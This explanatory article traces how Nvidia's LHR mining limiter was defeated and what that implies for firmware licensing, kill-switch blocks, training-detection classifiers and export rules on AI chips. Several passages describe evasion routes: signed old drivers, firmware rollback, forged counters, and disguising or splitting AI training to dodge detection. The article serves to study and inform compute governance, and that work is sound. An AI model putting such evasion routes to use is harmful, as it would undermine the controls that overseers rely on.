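On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could fully unlock most limited cards. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reported that the Polish site Benchmark.pl had independently confirmed this. At first the unlock worked only for Ethereum on Windows. NiceHash did not reveal its method, presumably to keep Nvidia from blocking it, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. The announcement came about ten weeks after the Lapsus$ theft, but the timing alone does not show that NiceHash used stolen files.

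The exceptions were the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB version of the RTX 3080, which came out in 2022 with a third version of the limiter. That version lasted less than two weeks longer than the earlier ones. On 19 May, NiceHash released software that recovered 90% of the speed on these cards too, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

Nvidia itself seems to have dropped the limit in October 2022, a month after the Merge. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that a Reddit user found an RTX 3080 Ti reached 112 MH/s with driver 522.25, although Nvidia's release notes did not mention the change. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* names a Linux driver that also lacked the limit. TechPowerUp saw the change as an attempt to clear unsold stock.

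In both March 2021 and October 2022, owners could restore full speed by installing a different driver, without replacing the card's firmware. The firmware and chip could check that a driver was genuine, but they evidently relied on the driver to help enforce the limit.

### Whether the limiter helped gamers

The limiter could help gamers only if it led miners to buy fewer GeForce cards and this made cards cheaper or easier to find. TechPowerUp reported an estimate that miners and scalpers (people who resell scarce goods at a profit) bought about 25% of current-generation graphics cards in the first quarter of 2021, or around 700,000. Some of the scalpers' cards would have ended up with gamers, so by this estimate miners' share was less than 25%.

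The available evidence shows little price difference between limited and unrestricted cards, although limited cards should have been noticeably cheaper if miners were setting prices. In June 2021, Tom's Hardware's *GPU Stock Up Overseas As Crypto-Limited RTX Cards Arrive* found that European shops listed both kinds in about the same price ranges, though a range covering several models could hide a gap on any one of them. On a hardware forum, apparently in early 2022, one user put the unrestricted RTX 3060 Ti at $900 and the limited one at $800, but saw no difference for the RTX 3080. Another user, legcramp, agreed about the RTX 3080. These are only two people's impressions of the resale market.

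Prices fell after Nvidia extended the limit. The RTX 30 series had peaked in mid-May 2021 at 204% above list price, according to figures from the German site 3DCenter in HotHardware's *Latest AMD And NVIDIA Graphics Card Pricing Trend Is A Bad Omen*. The hardware news site Wccftech credited the limiter with the lower prices that followed, but AMD's cards, which had no limiter, also became cheaper. TechSpot (2021) found in June that resale prices had dropped by about 25% for the RTX 3080 and 3070, by 15% for the RTX 3060 and by 14–20% for AMD's RX 6800 and 6700 cards. Mining had become less profitable over the same month, which would have lowered prices with or without the limiter.

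The RTX 3090 is another useful comparison because Nvidia never limited it. In a mid-2021 report on eBay prices, Tom's Hardware found that prices had fallen by around 10% for the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 and by less for the RTX 3090, as one would expect if the limiter were working. However, Nvidia had just launched two more cards, which gave buyers other options. TechPowerUp reported the reverse for a period that began on 16 May, with prices falling 32% for the RTX 3090 and 25% for the RTX 3080 and 3070. Any effect of the limiter on prices was too small to show up consistently.

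By the end of the summer, prices were rising again. Between 29 August and 19 September 2021, the RTX 30 series rose from 159% to 170% of list price and AMD's cards from 164% to 174%, according to 3DCenter figures in TechPowerUp. Such similar increases suggest causes that affected both companies. TechSpot pointed to renewed mining activity, driven by a boom in digital collectibles (NFTs) on Ethereum. Supply also mattered. TechPowerUp (2021) mentioned news that Nvidia would halve shipments of the RTX 3060 and 3060 Ti in September.

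The RTX 3080 Ti had the smallest mark-up in the September figures, at 26%. The limiter may have contributed, but Nvidia had set the card's list price at €1,199 during the shortage, when it already knew how much people would pay. TechSpot still found the average price of the RTX 30 series rising late in the year, when nearly all new desktop cards had the limiter.

The lasting drop in graphics card prices came in 2022. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported that prices had been falling since at least the start of the year, and they kept falling after NiceHash defeated the limiter in May. Tom's Hardware's *Most GPUs Now Start Below MSRP* (2022) reported that the average price of a graphics card on eBay fell from $614 in June to $575 in July, and that by August most models were available below list price. The Merge was still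 a month away, but ether had already lost much of its value, and a miner who bought a card that summer had little time left to earn back its cost at any hash rate.

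## What the 2021 limits show about firmware limits on AI chips

Some researchers want AI chips to include functions, which they call hardware-enabled mechanisms, that help enforce rules on the chips' use, such as US export controls or a future treaty on AI training. For example, a chip might report its location or stop working unless its owner holds a valid licence. Nvidia's LHR limiter is a useful comparison because it restricted one kind of work on chips that buyers had in their possession, and many of those buyers could make money by defeating it.

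### The mining limit in AI policy writing

Policy writers have made little use of this precedent. The clearest example of its use is Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms*, which offered $2–10 million for designs, prototypes and security testing. It cites the mining limit and the iPhone's block on unapproved apps as rules that standard hardware security already enforces. It does not mention that miners had fully defeated the limit on most cards by May 2022. It also describes the limit in the present tense, although Nvidia had apparently dropped it in October 2022.

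Other papers use different examples. The summary of *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites iPhones, Google's data-centre chips and the security modules that some video games use against cheats. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which reviews 20 possible mechanisms, mentions Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme for switching processor features on and off. Most owners of these products have little to gain from breaking the protection, whereas miners with LHR cards lost income while the limit worked.

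### Offline licensing

The mining limit also comes up in Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, as a measure of how hard a new restriction would be to build. Petrie's design for "offline licensing" would work as follows:

1. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence, a small file that contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work).
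2. The chip checks the regulator's digital signature, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It permanently records the number, so the owner cannot use the licence again, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down as it runs. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a chip running at 1.5 GHz about eight days. The owner can request licences by email or through a website, so the chip never needs an internet connection.

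Petrie thought this was "probably simpler" than the mining limit because the chip does not have to recognise what a program is doing. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and that existing chips could have the system within a year. In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development.

The design depends on three security features, and the mining limit's history bears on each of them differently.

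A firmware limit on an AI chip needs verified firmware, meaning that the chip must refuse firmware its manufacturer has not signed. Nvidia's cards had signature checks, and none of the documented ways around the limiter clearly involved breaking them. The March 2021 driver got around the limiter because Nvidia had signed it by mistake. Petrie describes the same danger for AI chips, where a single faulty release could remain usable indefinitely on any chip whose owner never installs the correction. A stolen firmware signing key would be worse, because the thief could make altered firmware look genuine. In 2022, Lapsus$ claimed to have taken driver and firmware source code from Nvidia.

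**Protection against old versions.** Petrie's chip keeps a counter that can only go up, and it rejects firmware with a lower version number. The first RTX 3060 cards had no effective equivalent for drivers, so owners who had saved the March driver could keep using it. Nvidia strengthened the limit on later cards. TechPowerUp called the original version a poorly implemented driver check and reported that the newer cards relied on a new device ID. One newer card mined at about 21 MH/s from the start, while the earlier cards started at 40 MH/s and then slowed down.

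A counter does not help if the owner of an older chip never installs the firmware that raises it. Nvidia avoided this problem by not applying the limit to cards it had already sold. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update or make it a condition of buying more chips, and that each chip could send signed proof of its firmware version.

**Secure storage.** The mining limiter had no licences to track, so its history can't show whether this feature works. A licensed chip needs memory that its owner cannot reset to an earlier state, or the owner could reuse one licence forever. Petrie suggests using spare fuses on the chip, of which there may be only tens or hundreds. If each licence used one of 100 fuses, a chip with a five-year life could accept a new licence about every 18 days. With fewer fuses, each licence would have to last longer, so a stolen chip would run longer before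 it stopped.

Offline licensing would have prevented NBMiner's probable trick of mining in a way that the limiter did not fully recognise, because licensing counts clock cycles, which every program uses. But the chip must count them accurately, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone with full control of the host computer can reset or forge the counters on current chips. Licensing also burdens every user of the chip, while LHR did not restrict gaming.

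### Recognising AI training

A rule that applies only to AI training would require firmware to detect training, just as the 2021 limiter had to detect Ethash mining. Ethash was distinctive and miners could not change it, yet mining programs still recovered about 70% of full speed within six months of the limiter's launch.

AI developers have more freedom because they can change how their own software works. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers might add irrelevant calculations to disguise training, or split the training between data centres. The report is based on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers.

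According to Ansari, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power, network traffic and memory bandwidth. Researchers have not systematically tested them against people trying to avoid detection. Even without evasion, 95% may be too low for automatic enforcement. Suppose 500 of 10,000 computing jobs are AI training, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It correctly flags 475 training jobs but also flags 475 other jobs, so half of its alarms are false. That might be acceptable if an alarm leads to an inspector asking a question, but much less so if it slows the chip.

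Monfared and colleagues try to measure how busy a chip is without relying on the chip's own report of what it is doing. An outside computer sends the chip a problem containing random data and times the answer. If the chip is secretly doing other work, the answer should arrive late. One kind of problem uses matrix multiplication to occupy the Tensor Cores, and another tests whether data is in the chip's own memory. The method is meant to give useful evidence even when the owner controls both the host computer and the chip's firmware.

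A slow answer would show that something else was running, but not whether it was a language model or a weather simulation. Such a test would therefore suit an agreement to leave chips idle better than one that allowed some kinds of work and banned others. The tests also use power and computing time. Monfared and colleagues present the results as indicators of use and do not claim that they could withstand every attempt at deception.

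### Thousands of locks on one chip

Firmware licensing has a single point of failure, because an attacker who gets past one check can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block controls an essential circuit, such as a switch that routes data, and disables it when the block's allowance runs out. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is turned on. To renew it, the block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so old licences can't be reused and the block doesn't need to keep a permanent record.

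Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and repeat this on every chip. Petrie assumes an attacker with perhaps $1 billion who wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add defences against attacks that disturb a chip's voltage or measure its power use.

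This design mainly protects against physical attacks, which miners did not need to get around the 2021 limits. If all the blocks shared a design flaw, an attacker who found it could defeat them all, so Petrie recommends several independent designs. The blocks would also accept any correctly signed licence, including one issued by mistake or signed with a stolen key, so Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign. The blocks could go only into new chips, which would take years to design and even longer to replace the chips already in use.

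### The 170HX after 2026

The CMP 170HX is closer to an AI chip than any LHR card, since Nvidia built it around the same processor as the A100. In 2026 outsiders restored much of its disabled memory and computing power. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* reported that cards recently sold for $100–200 were listed at $1,200–2,000. *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* (MPAK, 2026) also described a roughly tenfold rise. These asking prices may be optimistic, since ten days later Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* still gave the price as $250.

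Usable memory rose from 8 GB to as much as 64 GB, but not every card could use that much reliably. Nvidia had made the cards from chips that fell short of the A100's standards, so some of the memory may have been faulty from the start. The link to the host computer remained slow because software cannot replace the parts missing from the circuit board.

The main restrictions had lasted nearly five years, much longer than the LHR limiter, but they were not necessarily stronger. For most of that time the card was cheap and few people wanted it. Tom's Hardware connects the new interest to a memory shortage and high prices for other cards. A limit can last for years because people have little reason to attack it, then fail when the hardware becomes valuable.

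### What the restrictions meant for export rules

US export controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The rules also consider performance density, or TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and measures 826 mm². With all its compute units at full speed (70, against the A100's 108), the 170HX would have a TPP of:

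312 × 70/108 × 16 ≈ 3,235

| Card | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | TPP | TPP per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170HX as niconiconi measured it in 2023 | 42 | 672 | 0.8 |
| 170HX with 70 units at full speed | 202 | 3,235 | 3.9 |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 |

In October 2023, the US Commerce Department set thresholds for two groups of controlled chips. The stricter group covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The A100 meets both tests. The other group includes chips with a TPP of 2,400–4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92. The 170HX would fall into this group at full speed, but at its measured speed it would be well below the thresholds for either group.

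It therefore matters whether the rules count disabled capacity. The A100's chip has 128 compute units, but its usual TPP counts only the 108 that Nvidia left active, so units permanently disabled at the factory evidently do not count. It is less clear whether the rules count the full speed of active units that firmware slows down. They refer to the highest speed theoretically possible, which could be read as including the speed that firmware holds back. However, they exempt chips below a TPP of 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, and Nvidia sold the 170HX for mining.

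The 3,235 figure is also an upper limit for the cards that outsiders unlocked. Digital Citizen gives their speed as about 48 trillion 8-bit operations per second. With working Tensor Cores, 70 units should reach about 404 trillion, so the Tensor Cores apparently remained unavailable. Even so, a regulator who exempted a chip because of a firmware limit would be relying on that limit to last as long as the chip. By 2026 a 170HX in China could gain memory and speed without any further export.

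### How far the comparison holds

LHR shows that a chip company can introduce a restriction quickly, since it covered nearly all new desktop cards in Nvidia's range at the time within about eight months. Nvidia could do this because it controlled the chip, the firmware and the official drivers, as it does for its AI chips. But miners had already recovered much of the lost speed by then, so LHR does not show that a restriction introduced quickly will last.

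The limiter still delayed miners. A limited card mining from the RTX 3060's launch until the Merge would have done about 71% as much Ethereum mining as an unrestricted card, assuming it ran at 50% of full speed until mid-August 2021, 70% until 7 May 2022 and 100% afterwards. Miners couldn't recover the lost income, so even a temporary limit had some effect. Delay might similarly help export controls, because AI chips lose their lead as newer ones appear. A ban on training a particular dangerous model is different, since a single successful run could defeat its purpose.

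Owners of AI chips would often have more to gain from removing a limit than miners did. In the payback example for a $600 gaming card, removing the limit added $2 a day to a miner's income. An AI developer with thousands of restricted chips could justify spending millions of dollars to break the limit, and a government might care little about the cost. The 170HX shows that even hobbyists will try to unlock an old card when its disabled memory is valuable enough.

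Advanced AI chips have far fewer owners than GeForce cards, which makes inspections easier. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. But it took only a few programmers to defeat the mining limiter, and other owners then downloaded their software. Nvidia knew the limit had failed because NiceHash announced its success publicly, whereas a company or government that unlocked its own AI chips would have good reason to keep it secret.

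Miners had physical access to their cards and could have attacked the hardware, but software was enough. The episode therefore provides little evidence about how well a chip resists physical tampering. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not usually designed to stop a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. Ansari argues that perfect protection is unnecessary if breaking a chip costs more than obeying the rules, or leaves marks that an inspector can find.

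The biggest difference between the 2021 limits and limits on AI chips is probably legal. A miner who defeated the limiter had little to fear from Nvidia, while a cloud company caught tampering with licensed chips could lose access to new ones or face prosecution. Longview Philanthropy therefore expects these mechanisms to work best against people who want to cheat but are afraid of being caught. They would do less against a smuggler beyond the reach of US courts or a government willing to break an agreement openly.

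### Nvidia's position and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia chose to limit mining for commercial reasons, to separate miners from gamers. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip companies could likewise gain from AI monitoring, since some customers buy cheaper gaming cards for data centres against Nvidia's terms of use. Petrie adds that Nvidia might accept licensing if it could then sell to customers it currently can't sell to.

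Nvidia has publicly opposed giving anyone the power to shut down its chips. In a 2025 blog post, it called a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also said its chips contain no kill switches or back doors. LHR does not contradict that statement, because Nvidia told buyers about the limit and could not use it to turn off a card remotely. But Nvidia also meant the limiter to be beyond the user's control, so it has not always objected to that in itself. A kill switch adds the danger that someone could steal or misuse the power to disable every chip at once.

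The Chip Security Act partly avoids this dispute. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. It would require high-performance AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, and these might include regular location checks. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that it does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation.

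The Center favours measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a server, which it says could locate a chip to within about 50 miles after a software update. This method would not have to recognise a program or slow it down, as the mining limiter tried to do. The chip would still have to prove its identity with a key that its owner could not copy to another machine, and officials would have to act when a chip was found in the wrong country or stopped responding.
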